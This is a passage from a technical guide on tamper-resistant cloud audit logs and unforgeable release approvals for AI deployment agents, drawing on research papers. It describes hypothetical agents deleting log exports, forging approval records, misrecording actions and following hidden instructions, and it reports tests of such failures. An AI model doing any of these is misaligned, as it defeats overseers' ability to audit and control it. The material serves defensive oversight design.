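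The agent has no role on the organisation or in the archive project, so Google refuses its requests to delete the aggregated sink or the archived files. But the agent can shut down its own project. Google Cloud treats a project's deletion as a request to delete all its resources, which would include the _Required bucket with its 400 days of entries. An agent is unlikely to do this just to save on logging, because the shutdown would also take down the software it had released, but it might if it mistook the project for an abandoned one. The copy in the archive project would survive.

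### Microsoft Azure

#### The Activity Log

Azure's Activity Log records control-plane operations, such as creating a virtual machine or changing who may use a store of secrets. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* states that collection is on by default and that customers can't change or delete entries. Azure deletes entries after 90 days. An entry usually appears 3 to 20 minutes after the event, so an alert based on the log can arrive well after a fast agent has acted.

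The log usually omits read operations. It is the only place Azure records who created a resource. If the company hasn't exported the log and finds an unexplained server after four months, it can't tell from Azure's records whether the agent or an engineer created it.

Operations inside a resource, such as a request to a database, go into separate resource logs, which Azure doesn't collect until the customer asks for them. If the approvals table is in Azure SQL Database, selecting the "audit" category for export doesn't turn on auditing for the database, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. Auditing is a separate setting in the database service, so an engineer could set up a valid export and still have no record of who changed an approval.

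#### Exporting to an archive subscription

Azure exports logs through diagnostic settings, each of which specifies what to collect from one source and where to send it. The destination can be a searchable workspace, which can keep Activity Log entries for up to 12 years, or a storage account, which stores logs as files. Either can be in a different subscription from the source, so the company can create a subscription for the archive and give the agent no role there.

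On Azure, whoever creates a diagnostic setting that sends logs to another subscription needs access to both subscriptions. Somebody may give an agent that sets up infrastructure rights in the archive so that it can configure the export, and then forget to remove them. A person or a separate role should therefore create the diagnostic settings. On Google Cloud, the archive's owner can let the sink write to the archive without giving the sink's creator any access.

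Microsoft says data should start to arrive within 90 minutes and suggests investigating if none has arrived after 24 hours. Its troubleshooting advice also covers settings that disappear because the resource's identifier contains an accented letter.

The larger problem is that an Azure subscription's owner controls its diagnostic settings. AWS gives member accounts a copy of the organisation trail that they can't delete, and Google's aggregated sinks are outside the project. On Azure, the company has to add a safeguard above the subscription level.

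#### Settings and policies above the subscription

A management group contains subscriptions and other management groups. If the company creates a diagnostic setting for the top group, Azure exports the Activity Log events of all the groups below it and many of the events from their subscriptions. The agent has no role on the top group, so it can't remove this setting.

The management group's export doesn't include every subscription event. Azure Resource Manager, which handles most management requests, labels its events with their place in the hierarchy, but some Azure services write events without that label, and those events don't reach the management group. Microsoft recommends accepting duplicates rather than risking gaps, so the company should export from both the management group and the subscription, then remove duplicates when it searches the archive. If the agent deletes the subscription's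 export setting, the archive still receives most control-plane events but loses those without a label.

Resource logs have no such fallback, because each resource needs its own diagnostic setting. Azure Policy, a service that checks resources against rules, can help. An administrator can assign a rule to a management group so that it applies to all the subscriptions in that group. One kind of rule finds resources without the required diagnostic setting and can create it, but it doesn't recover the entries that Azure failed to export in the meantime. Another kind blocks deletion of chosen resources. As with an SCP on AWS, the company should test such a rule by trying to delete a setting with the agent's own role.

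#### Unlocked and locked policies

Azure calls files in a storage account blobs and groups them in containers. A company can protect the exported logs with a time-based retention policy, and the retention period starts when each blob is created. If the company sets a five-year period on a container, a blob that is already a year old stays protected for another four years.

Every such policy starts unlocked so that the customer can test it. An administrator can remove an unlocked policy, so a company that never locks it has an archive that its own administrators can empty. The unlocked state gives less protection than AWS's governance mode, which requires a special permission to delete a file early. Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* explains that once the policy is locked, an administrator can extend the retention period but can't shorten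 it or delete the policy.

According to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, a locked time-based policy on any container also prevents anyone from deleting the storage account that holds it, but an unlocked policy does not. Even after a log file's retention period expires, Azure lets people delete the file but not overwrite it with a false one.

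It is less clear whether locked blobs survive if someone deletes the whole archive subscription. When a customer asked about this on the Microsoft Q&A forum, someone replied that deletion is subject to the retention policy, which doesn't settle the question. The company should assume the blobs might not survive and limit who can cancel the subscription.

#### What the agent can do as subscription owner

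Suppose the agent again tries to save money on logging, this time as the owner of an Azure subscription. The company exports logs from both the subscription and the management group, and the archive has a locked policy.

| What the agent tries | Result | What the reviewer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Activity Log entries | Azure doesn't allow it | The last 90 days of entries |
| Delete the subscription's export | Succeeds unless a policy blocks it | Earlier files, and many later events from the management group |
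| Delete the export of a database's resource log | Succeeds unless a policy blocks it | Earlier files only |
| Delete the management group's export | Azure refuses | Everything that export covers |
| Delete files in the archive | Azure refuses | All the archived files |

The agent can stop some exports but can't remove what the archive already holds. Microsoft's *Migrate from diagnostic settings storage retention to Azure Storage lifecycle management* confirms that deleting a diagnostic setting leaves the earlier logs in the storage account. Deleting the setting is also a management operation, so it should appear in the Activity Log, where it can trigger an alert. The third of the five attempts does the most damage because the database's resource log may be the only record of a forged approval.

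### The three platforms compared

The table applies to companies that have set up an archive outside the agent's account, project or subscription, as described above and in the AWS section.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Event history of management events, 90 days | Admin Activity and System Event logs, 400 days | Activity Log, 90 days |
| Who can stop the export | The management account, and delegated administrators unless an SCP denies it | Holders of a logging or owner role on the organisation or folder | The subscription's owner for its own settings, unless a policy blocks it; the management group's administrators for the group's setting |
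| Who can shorten retention in the archive | Governance mode: holders of the bypass permission. Compliance mode: nobody for existing files, archive administrators for new ones | Archive administrators before the lock, nobody afterwards | Archive administrators before the lock, nobody afterwards |
| Top-level administrator outside the restrictions | Administrators of the management account | Administrators of the organisation | Global Administrators of the tenant |

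An agent with owner rights can do the most harm on Azure, where those rights include control of the subscription's log exports. Google Cloud offers the most protection by default, because it keeps control-plane log entries for more than a year. All three platforms need extra configuration to log operations on data, so by default there is no record of edits to most approval databases.

The people in the last row can stop future exports everywhere. On AWS, SCPs don't apply to the management account. On Google Cloud, an organisation's administrators can give themselves the roles that control its sinks, and on Azure a Global Administrator can take control of every subscription. None of these people can shorten a locked retention period, but they may be able to close or delete the account, project or subscription that contains the archive.

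### Several clouds, or one small account

A company can reduce its dependence on those administrators by sending a copy of the log to another provider. On Google Cloud, it can export entries through Pub/Sub, a message service from which outside programs can collect them. Google gives the monitoring services Splunk and Datadog as examples. On Azure, Event Hubs serves the same purpose. On AWS, a program with read-only access to the archive bucket could copy the files elsewhere, preferably after checking them against Amazon's signed digests, because AWS's validation command doesn't work on copies.

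Keeping a second copy of the logs with another provider helps most against an outsider with stolen credentials. Someone who takes over a Global Administrator's account can stop Azure's exports and perhaps delete the archive subscription, but can't access a copy on Google Cloud unless that administrator manages both with the same login. The second copy also survives if the company loses its account with the first provider, for example in a billing dispute. If the two copies differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the reviewer can look for where they diverge.

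A company that already uses two clouds can store each one's logs in the other, but it should first check the agent's roles on both. An agent that releases software on Azure and Google Cloud may have owner rights in each, and if the copies are in projects the agent manages, they aren't protected from it.

Copying logs to another cloud provider doesn't help a customer who distrusts the company itself, because the company owns both copies. An auditor or a large customer could instead hold a copy that the company can't delete. A Google Cloud sink can write to a project in another organisation, and Azure Lighthouse lets diagnostic settings send data to another company's tenant. The company could still stop sending entries, and the recipient could read everything in the log.

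A small firm may have a single Google Cloud project, no organisation above it and an agent with the Owner role. The firm can't use an aggregated sink, because those belong to organisations and folders. It can export log entries to another provider through an ordinary sink, but the agent can delete that sink. The other provider would then keep the entries it had already received but get no new ones. Later Admin Activity entries would still be in the _Required bucket, as long as the project exists.

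The firm should first replace the Owner role with narrower roles that cover releases but not logging, access management or project deletion. This takes some hours of work and requires no extra subscription. The export then protects against mistakes in those roles and against theft of the owner's own credentials. If the export passes through Pub/Sub, the agent shouldn't be able to delete the message queue either.

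Somebody also has to notice when entries stop arriving. In a small project, a night without entries could mean that nothing happened or that someone deleted the sink. To tell the difference, the firm can schedule a harmless configuration change every hour, such as updating a label on an unused resource, and have the receiving service send an alert if the matching entry doesn't arrive.

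## What logs outside the agent record and what they miss

A locked archive keeps only the entries it receives. Suppose a customer of the company with the deployment agent reports that a file is missing from the bucket of software builds. A reviewer wants to know who deleted it, at whose request and why. No single log contains all three facts, so the reviewer must combine records written in different places.

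### One deletion in four records

An engineer had asked the agent to free some storage. The agent wrote a short script to delete old builds and ran it with a terminal command. Four systems could have recorded this: the agent's runtime, a gateway (a separate service that receives the agent's tool calls and passes them to the tools), the operating system of the agent's machine, and the cloud platform. In shortened form, their records might look like this:

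```
runtime            request: free some storage
                   reason:  build-207 looks unused
                   command: python clean.py      result: done
gateway            14:02:10  deploy-agent  run_command "python clean.py"  allowed
operating system   14:02:10  python starts and opens clean.py
                   14:02:11  python connects to the storage service
cloud platform     14:02:11  agent-role-deploy  DeleteObject  build-207.zip
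```

Only the runtime's record gives a reason, and only the cloud platform's record confirms which file the storage service deleted.

| Record | Who can write or change it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime's transcript | The runtime, and an agent that can run commands as the same user | What a script does after it starts; anything the runtime fails to save |
| Gateway log | The gateway and its administrators | What a tool does after the call; actions that take another route |
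| Operating system log | The kernel or a monitoring program, and the machine's administrators | The reason; what happens inside remote services |
| Cloud log | The cloud provider, though the company's administrators choose part of what it covers | The reason; activity on the agent's machine; most operations on data, by default |

Most agents already keep a record, the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the runtime alone wrote this record. Language models from two vendors read the source code, and neither found a framework whose record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Such records can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the runtime refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal.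 In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

A gateway can refuse a tool call as well as record it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it. It also notes that a log can cover an action without letting a reviewer reconstruct it, for instance if it shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query. Similarly, the gateway's entry for the deletion omits the file names, because they were in the script. If the company replaced the general terminal tool with one that deletes a single named build, the gateway would record the name. But if the agent still had a terminal and cloud credentials, it could delete files without using the gateway.

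The operating system can record the programs that a command starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. The tool reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption and after decryption, and it records the processes, files and connections that follow. To link the exchanges with this activity, it looks for child processes of the agent, for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and for file names or commands that appear in both. The tool slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

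Those links break if the effect comes later. If the agent schedules the clean-up script for the following night, the system's scheduler starts it, perhaps long after the agent has exited, so the deletion has no connection to the agent's processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it on to the files the agent writes and to any process that later opens them. This slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The tool traced the delayed effects to the right exchange in both test cases, but the paper does not measure how often it makes a false link or misses a real one.

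### Reads and writes of individual files

The cloud record in the example would not exist under default settings, because deleting a file is a data event, and CloudTrail logs data events only if the customer selects them. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* lists creating a bucket, deleting a bucket and changing a bucket's policy among the actions CloudTrail logs by default. The default log would also have no entry if the agent had copied a customer's file instead.

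The way a program deletes files also affects the log. One request can delete many files, and the S3 web console works this way by default. According to AWS (2025), CloudTrail used to log such a request as a single event that identified the requester and the bucket but none of the files. Since June 2025 it has also logged an event for each file, so a bulk deletion of 40 files produces 41 events. Customers can turn off the per-file events, so a reviewer who counts deletions needs to know whether they are on.

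AWS charges extra for data events, and a busy bucket produces a lot of them. A company can reduce the cost by logging only certain buckets, groups of files or operations. For the builds bucket, logging writes and deletions would be enough to show who removed the file. For a bucket of customers' personal data, the company should log reads too, because someone who steals a file usually leaves the original in place. The company should keep a dated list of what it chose to log. Otherwise a reviewer may take the absence of entries as evidence that nothing happened.

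The same applies to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. AWS classes activity in AgentCore's gateway, runtime and memory as data events, and the customer has to turn on logging for each of the three.

No setting adds the agent's reason to the cloud log. The entry for a deleted build looks the same whether an engineer asked for the deletion or the agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists "decision rationale" among the fields for the agent's own log and treats CloudTrail as a complement to it. The model writes that rationale itself, and it may not match the real cause of the decision.

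### An identity for the agent

The cloud entry also identifies the agent only if nobody else uses its role. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the part of a CloudTrail entry that describes the requester shows the identity type, the credentials and, for temporary credentials, how the requester obtained them. If the agent borrows an engineer's role, the log won't show which of them acted, so the engineer can be blamed for what the agent did or can blame the agent for their own actions.

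AWS's 2026 guidance on agents treats letting agents use human users' roles as a high risk. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name such as "agent-role-deploy" and a tag that marks it as an agent. The name is more useful than the tag when a reviewer searches the log, because CloudTrail shows tags mainly for management events, and only when the program attached them to its session. Similarly, when several agents share an account, the reviewer can't tell which one acted.

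The agent must also be unable to switch to a human role. AWS suggests a service control policy that stops any role with the agent tag from assuming a role tagged for human operators. Without it, a misconfigured agent could switch from its own role to an engineer's and act under the engineer's name.

Many agents act for a particular user, and the log should name both the agent and the user. In AWS's design, the user signs in to the application, and the agent passes the user's token to an identity service, which checks it and issues the agent a new one. The new token identifies the agent and includes a statement, called a claim, that identifies the user. The agent never uses the user's credentials for its own requests. The service that receives the new token can apply the user's permissions, and it should record both identities in its log.

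Logging needs more care when agents work through other agents or tools. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party tool to call an outside service. If the log records only the second agent, the reviewer can't see who started the work. On AWS, an agent that assumes a sub-agent's role can put its own identifier in the session name, which appears in CloudTrail. Agents that exchange messages through AgentCore each keep their own role, so they have to pass along a shared identifier for the task. A gateway also has its own role, so if two agents use the same gateway, the company should check that they can be told apart in the log of the service behind it.

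Coding assistants on engineers' computers are harder to separate from the engineers because they often use the engineers' own permissions. AWS marks requests that arrive through the MCP servers it manages, so a company can write a policy that, for example, blocks deletions by that route but still lets the engineer delete files directly. Servers that a company runs itself don't add the mark, so its developers have to modify the server's code to attach tags when the server assumes a role.

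### Comparing the agent's log with another record

Once the cloud log names the agent reliably, the company can use it to test whether the agent's own log is complete. The reviewer first needs a statement precise enough to test. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent logs everything it deletes" specifies almost none of this. A testable version would be:

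```
policy:    logging rule, version 2: one entry for each file the agent deletes
scope:     the builds bucket, 1-30 September 2026
records:   the agent's log, written by its runtime
           data events for the bucket, written by AWS
rule:      contradicted if the agent deleted a file without logging it
           supported if the data events cover the whole month and
           every deletion by the agent has an entry in its log
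           otherwise undecidable
```

In this invented example, the agent's log lists 212 deletions in September and AWS recorded 215 under the agent's role. Comparing totals is a poor test because entries missing from one log offset entries missing from the other, so the reviewer has to match individual entries in both directions. CloudTrail doesn't store events in any particular order, so the reviewer matches them by file name, session and approximate time. This gives 207 matches, with five entries only in the agent's log and eight only in AWS's.

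| Entries | Found in | What the reviewer learns | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | Both | The file, session and time agree | Consistent with it |
| 2 | Agent's log only | AWS dated them 1 October, because its clock was slightly ahead | Consistent with it |
| 3 | Agent's log only | The files never left the bucket | None, but the agent's log is wrong |
| 5 | AWS's log only | One script deleted them, and the agent logged only the command | Contradict it |
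| 1 | AWS's log only | The runtime repeated a request after a timeout | None, because the log has the deletion |
| 2 | AWS's log only | The session name matches no known run of the agent | Undecidable |

The script's deletion of five files contradicts the claim. The last two deletions alone would not show whether the claim is true, since an engineer may have used the agent's role or one run's log may have gone missing. If the script had deleted two files instead of five, both logs would have contained 212 entries, and a reviewer who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

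A single unlogged deletion refutes the claim that a log is complete, but a reviewer who wants to support the claim needs evidence that no such deletion took place. Zhao proves that the agent's own records can never supply that evidence, because an unlogged deletion leaves the log, its signatures and any fingerprint held by a witness unchanged.

The outside record has to be complete too. For September, the reviewer should check the management events to confirm that nobody changed which data events were logged that month. The reviewer should also look at deletions from the bucket by every role, in case the agent had access to a second role. Even then, Zhao notes, the comparison can't rule out an action that bypassed every record.

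Zhao's chapter describes a method and applies it to a constructed case, without running an agent. Dai and colleagues tested the idea by keeping a record outside the runtime of everything it exchanged with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the runtime's own, checking each for entries missing from the other. In 28 runs, they made a runtime omit or invent an entry. The runtime's hash chain passed verification every time, but the comparison revealed the false record in all 28 runs.

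In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began and then altered copies of the resulting records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. On an earlier set, it detected 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions for text that runtimes normally write themselves. A company that tries this would probably need to spend time on such exceptions. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not hold for an agent that works for days.

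Reading the agent's record carefully was a much weaker check. One model that read the records without the outside copy flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered records.

### Rich records inside, sparse records outside

Engineers disagree about where to focus their logging effort. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) argues for detailed recording inside the agent's program. Its software saves the agent's method calls, prompts, stated reasoning, and exchanges with databases and other services. A reviewer with such a log can see that the agent considered build-207 unused, which explains the deletion and suggests how to prevent another. Nian and colleagues give another reason for detail. If a policy check blocks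 an agent's first attempt to send an email and a later attempt succeeds, a log with only the final email makes the retry look like an ordinary message.

Zheng and colleagues reply that recorders inside the program need constant updates as agent frameworks change, and that an agent can evade them with a single shell command. AgentTrace also writes much of its log to local files from the agent's own process. It is designed never to let a logging failure stop the agent, so the agent can act while the recorder is failing. An outside log avoids these problems but captures less context. Zheng and colleagues write that a system monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a hijacked one writing malicious code.

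The two kinds of record serve different purposes, and a company can keep both without storing everything twice. The runtime writes the detailed log and sends it promptly to the archive. The gateway or the cloud platform writes a short entry for each action that matters, with the time, the agent's identity, the action and its target. Zhao recommends limiting this second record to the fields the decision rule needs. If both records carry the same identifier for each action, a program can match them every night, and people only have to review the mismatches.

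This arrangement can fail if the logs are kept for different periods. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If the company classes the agent's detailed log as operational and a customer complains after four months, the logged reason for the deletion will be gone, although the cloud entry will remain.

A company that can make only one improvement should usually start outside the agent, by giving the agent its own role and turning on data events for the most important files and tables. The agent's runtime probably keeps a transcript already, but data events only cover activity after they are turned on.

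A reviewer can also use outside records to check the agent's reasons. In the transcript, the agent says that build-207 looked unused. If the company had logged reads of the bucket, the reviewer could check whether anyone had downloaded the file recently. A download by the customer's server the day before would show that the agent was wrong and probably never checked.

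## Approval records that an agent cannot forge or reuse

The deployment agent can no longer alter the archived log, but it can still write to the approvals table. Logging data events would reveal a forged row, but perhaps only after the agent had finished the release. The company needs approvals that only a person can give, and something other than the agent to check them before each release.

### Why a stored "yes" proves little

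Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions an approval must meet to protect against a faulty or hijacked agent. Someone who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. European payment rules apply a condition similar to the second one to remote payments. They tie the code that authenticates a payment to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid.

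Most common forms of approval fail at least one of these conditions:

| Form of approval | Who could have produced it | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Anyone who can write in the chat, perhaps including the agent | Whatever the agent's question described |
| Row in a table the agent can edit | The agent or the person | Whatever the row contains at the moment |
| One-time code that a person gives the agent | The person | Nothing in particular |
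| Click on a page whose text the agent wrote | The person | The agent's description of the action |
| Permission for a whole session or tool | The person | Every later action that fits |

A chat transcript can show a confirmation from someone who wasn't entitled to give it, even when the agent asks before acting. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to make agents fail. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner and had no authority to approve it.

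Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and concluded from their reading of the interfaces that none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

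### One release from request to execution

The company has to start with the agent's permissions. An agent with administrator rights could skip the approval and change the production servers directly, so the company takes away its right to release software and its right to change anyone's permissions. It then creates an approvals account, where the agent has no role, and runs two small programs there:

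```
deployment account    the agent builds and tests software, then requests a release
approvals account     the approval service collects and stores approvals
                      the executor checks them and carries out releases
log archive account   receives log entries from both programs
```

The two programs run under different roles. The executor can read an approval and record its use, but it can't create one. In an invented example, one release goes like this:

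1. At 14:00 the agent asks to release commit 7c41e9. A commit is a recorded snapshot of all the files in a code repository. The approval service fetches the commit itself and computes a hash that covers the commit, the command and the target servers.
2. The service builds an approval page from those details. If the agent has sent an explanation, the page displays it in a separate box labelled as the agent's text.
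3. The manager opens the page on a phone and approves with a passkey, a private key that a person's device holds for signing in. The service includes the request's hash in the data that the phone signs.
4. The service stores the signed approval with an expiry time 30 minutes later.
5. The executor fetches the files and recomputes the hash. It checks that the hash matches, the signature is valid, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it. It marks the approval as used, then runs the release.
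6. Both programs send their log entries to the archive.

The finished record looks like this:

```
approval:      a-2207
approved by:   j.meyer, passkey on registered phone
action:        release commit 7c41e9 to the production servers
request hash:  5be0...
approved at:   14:03:20      expires at: 14:33:20
used at:       14:06:41      by: release-executor
result:        completed at 14:09:02
```

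The agent has no access to the key on the manager's phone, so it can't sign as the manager. An administrator of the approvals account could add a row to the table by hand but couldn't give it a valid signature. An auditor with the manager's public key can check the signatures without trusting the table. The remaining danger is that an administrator could register a new passkey in the manager's name, so the service should log every registration and a second person should confirm it.

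In step 5, the executor marks the approval as used before the release, so a crash between the two only means that the manager has to approve again. If the release came first, a crash before the marking would leave a used approval looking unused. Two copies of the executor might also read "unused" at the same moment, so the check and the mark have to be a single database operation that only one copy can complete.

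The approval expires because the manager judged the release under the conditions at 14:03. By the next morning, another release may have changed the servers, so the same files could have a different effect. If nobody answers a request, Jing's system refuses it after a fixed time and, to keep the record accurate, doesn't attribute the refusal to anyone.

| What happens after the approval | What the executor finds | Result |
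|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the same release again | The approval's use is on record | Refusal |
| Somebody changes a file in the release | The hash differs | Refusal |
| The agent waits until 15:00 | The approval has expired | Refusal |
| Somebody adds a row without the manager | The signature is missing or invalid | Refusal |
| Nothing changes, but the manager never read the page | Everything matches | Release |

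Kodathala and colleagues stress that, with a passkey, the phone signs the data without displaying what they mean, so the manager has to rely on the page. The signature proves only that the manager's phone signed this hash. The manager depends on the approval service to show the right details, which is a good reason to keep that program small and out of the agent's reach.

In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, which used scripted tests and simulated approvers, adding a second device, such as a phone, had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. However, the simpler confirmation is no longer independent if the agent takes over the machine, and it leaves no signature for an outsider to check.

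### What the hash has to cover

An approval can name the exact content of a file and still miss most of what a release does. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of deploy.yml, a file that tells the release system to run Terraform. Terraform creates the cloud resources described in a directory of other files. One of those files sets permissions. If the approval contains only the hash of deploy.yml, somebody can edit the permissions file afterwards and the hash will still match.

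This happens without any attacker. In the history of 20 public repositories, Hossen found 542 commits that changed a file the run reads. In 296 of them (54.6%), the file a reviewer would have approved stayed the same. One repository accounts for 130 of those, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen chose the repositories to cover different ways one file relies on others, so the figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is in general. It does show that checking a single file would often miss ordinary changes.

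The simplest remedy is to approve a whole commit and run exactly that commit, as in the example above. The approval still doesn't cover the current state of the cloud account or anything the release fetches from elsewhere, such as software packages. Terraform can narrow that gap because it can save a plan of proposed changes and then carry out the operations in that plan. The manager could approve the plan's hash.

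A standing approval, such as permission to restart the test servers until Friday, has to be tied to the files that the action reads, because an approval tied to a commit would end at the next commit. In Hossen's repositories, the company would have had to renew the file-based approval at about one commit in ten.

The agent shouldn't choose which files an approval record covers. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to write approval records that covered every file a run depends on. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records but disagreed about which files to include. In 16 runs on one Terraform deployment, they chose five different sets, and two runs left out every Terraform file. Those two records were well formed and had correct hashes, so nothing in them would have alerted a reviewer. Hossen recommends that the checking program compute the hash itself and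 take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as Terraform's own record of its inputs or a reviewed list in the repository.

### Jing's test of content checks and single use

Jing built the four-part system of planner, gate, executor and auditor and measured what its approval checks add. The evaluation used 313 prepared cases on one Windows computer. They include 54 legitimate tasks and 31 cases in which something changed after the approval or a request misused an approval. Jing, an independent researcher, wrote the system, the cases and the paper alone, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

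Jing's original version compared only the stated intent of an action with the approval, so a script could change between approval and execution. In a later version, the executor hashed the script again just before running it. This version blocked 28 of 31 altered actions (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%). The two versions differed only in this check, so the improvement comes from the check. Jing also executed seven altered actions against a decoy file. Two deleted the file under the original version, and none ran under the later one.

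Making approvals single-use raised the block rate for reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%, though the main text doesn't give the number of cases. The fault had been easy to overlook because a reused approval produced an ordinary-looking record. Jing found it only by presenting a used approval again. The company with the deployment agent should likewise test its executor with used, expired and altered approvals.

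Jing's system appends every decision, execution and result to one log file, and it consults the same file to see whether someone has already used an approval. This is the file that lost entries when several processes wrote at once:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

If one of the lost entries recorded the use of an approval, that approval could look unused. Jing fixed the fault with a lock that lets only one process write at a time and a command that forces each entry onto the disk. After the fix, five repetitions at each level lost no entries, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay would be negligible for a release that takes minutes but could matter for an agent that logs thousands of small operations. Jing also found that the program reading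 the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so a company needs a separate check that counts them.

The full system refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, an operating-system feature that confines a program to certain files and directories, and none from the approval gate. The gate allowed work in a temporary directory and the sandbox didn't, so the system approved some tasks and then couldn't carry them out. A company could avoid much of this by making the gate and the sandbox allow the same directories. The percentage is rough because it rests on a model of the sandbox that Jing corrected case by case, and because with only 54 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 22%.

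Jing watched altered and reused approvals succeed, which is good evidence that leaving out either check creates a real gap. The results are weak evidence of how often that would happen in another company's system.

### Required reviewers on GitHub

GitHub, a platform for storing and releasing code, already offers part of this arrangement. It can hold a deployment until a reviewer approves it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a company can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve. An optional setting stops whoever started the deployment from approving it.

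GitHub's *Review deployments* explains that a deployment can read the environment's secrets, such as passwords and access keys, only after a reviewer approves it. If the company stores its production credentials only in those secrets, the deployment agent can prepare a release but can't carry it out alone. This works only if the agent has its own GitHub account and can't use a reviewer's.

Some users can bypass GitHub's deployment rules and force a waiting deployment through, so the company has to keep that right away from the agent and watch for its use. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, GitHub offers required reviewers only for public repositories, which excludes many small companies. Approval also doesn't always guarantee that the deployed code is the code the reviewer approved. Hossen notes that some release procedures fetch the latest version of a branch, a named line of development,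 after the reviewer has acted, so they could include a commit added in between. The procedure should instead fetch the commit that started it.

### Agents that approve each other

If the company replaces the manager with a second agent to get answers at any hour, giving that agent its own role isn't enough to restore separation of duties. Separation of duties depends on two parties being able to disagree, and agents that use the same model may make the same mistake or follow the same malicious text.

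How well an approving agent catches attacks also depends on what it reads. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the requesting agent's own description of an action, and 98% when they saw details that trusted code had taken from the action itself. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material.

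When one agent hands work to another, its instruction can be mistaken for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that can replace a person's approval of a coding agent's actions. When the main agent gives a task to a sub-agent, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. The user would therefore appear to have authorised everything if the check had access only to the sub-agent's conversation. Anthropic also runs the check at the handover, when it can still detect that the main agent chose the task.

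Anthropic tested this check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If the company stored such a decision as an approval, the authentic record would show consent that the user never gave.

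GitHub sets approval rules for Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers, and lets customers change them. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a person asks Copilot's coding agent for a change, someone else has to give the required approval for the pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to the main code. The rule treats the requester much like an author.

Copilot can also review code. By default it only comments, and its reviews don't count as approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review*). In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). On 1 September, GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number, for the whole repository or only for certain files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature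 is off by default, and GitHub cancels the approval if anyone adds new commits.

A company that lets Copilot approve code changes should find out whether Copilot's approval can count for code that a Copilot agent wrote. If it can, a change could reach the main code without a person looking at it. At the very least, the company should not let Copilot approve changes to the files that control releases and permissions.

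The company could let an automated reviewer refuse a release before the manager sees the request, but allow only the manager to approve one. If the company does allow some automatic approvals, such as for small documentation changes, the record should name the policy and its version as the approver, so that anyone reading it can see that no person took part.

### Careless approvals and tired reviewers

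In the last row of the executor's table, the manager approved without reading and the release went ahead. The record of that approval is genuine and looks the same as the record of a careful approval. Recent measurements suggest that careless approvals are common.

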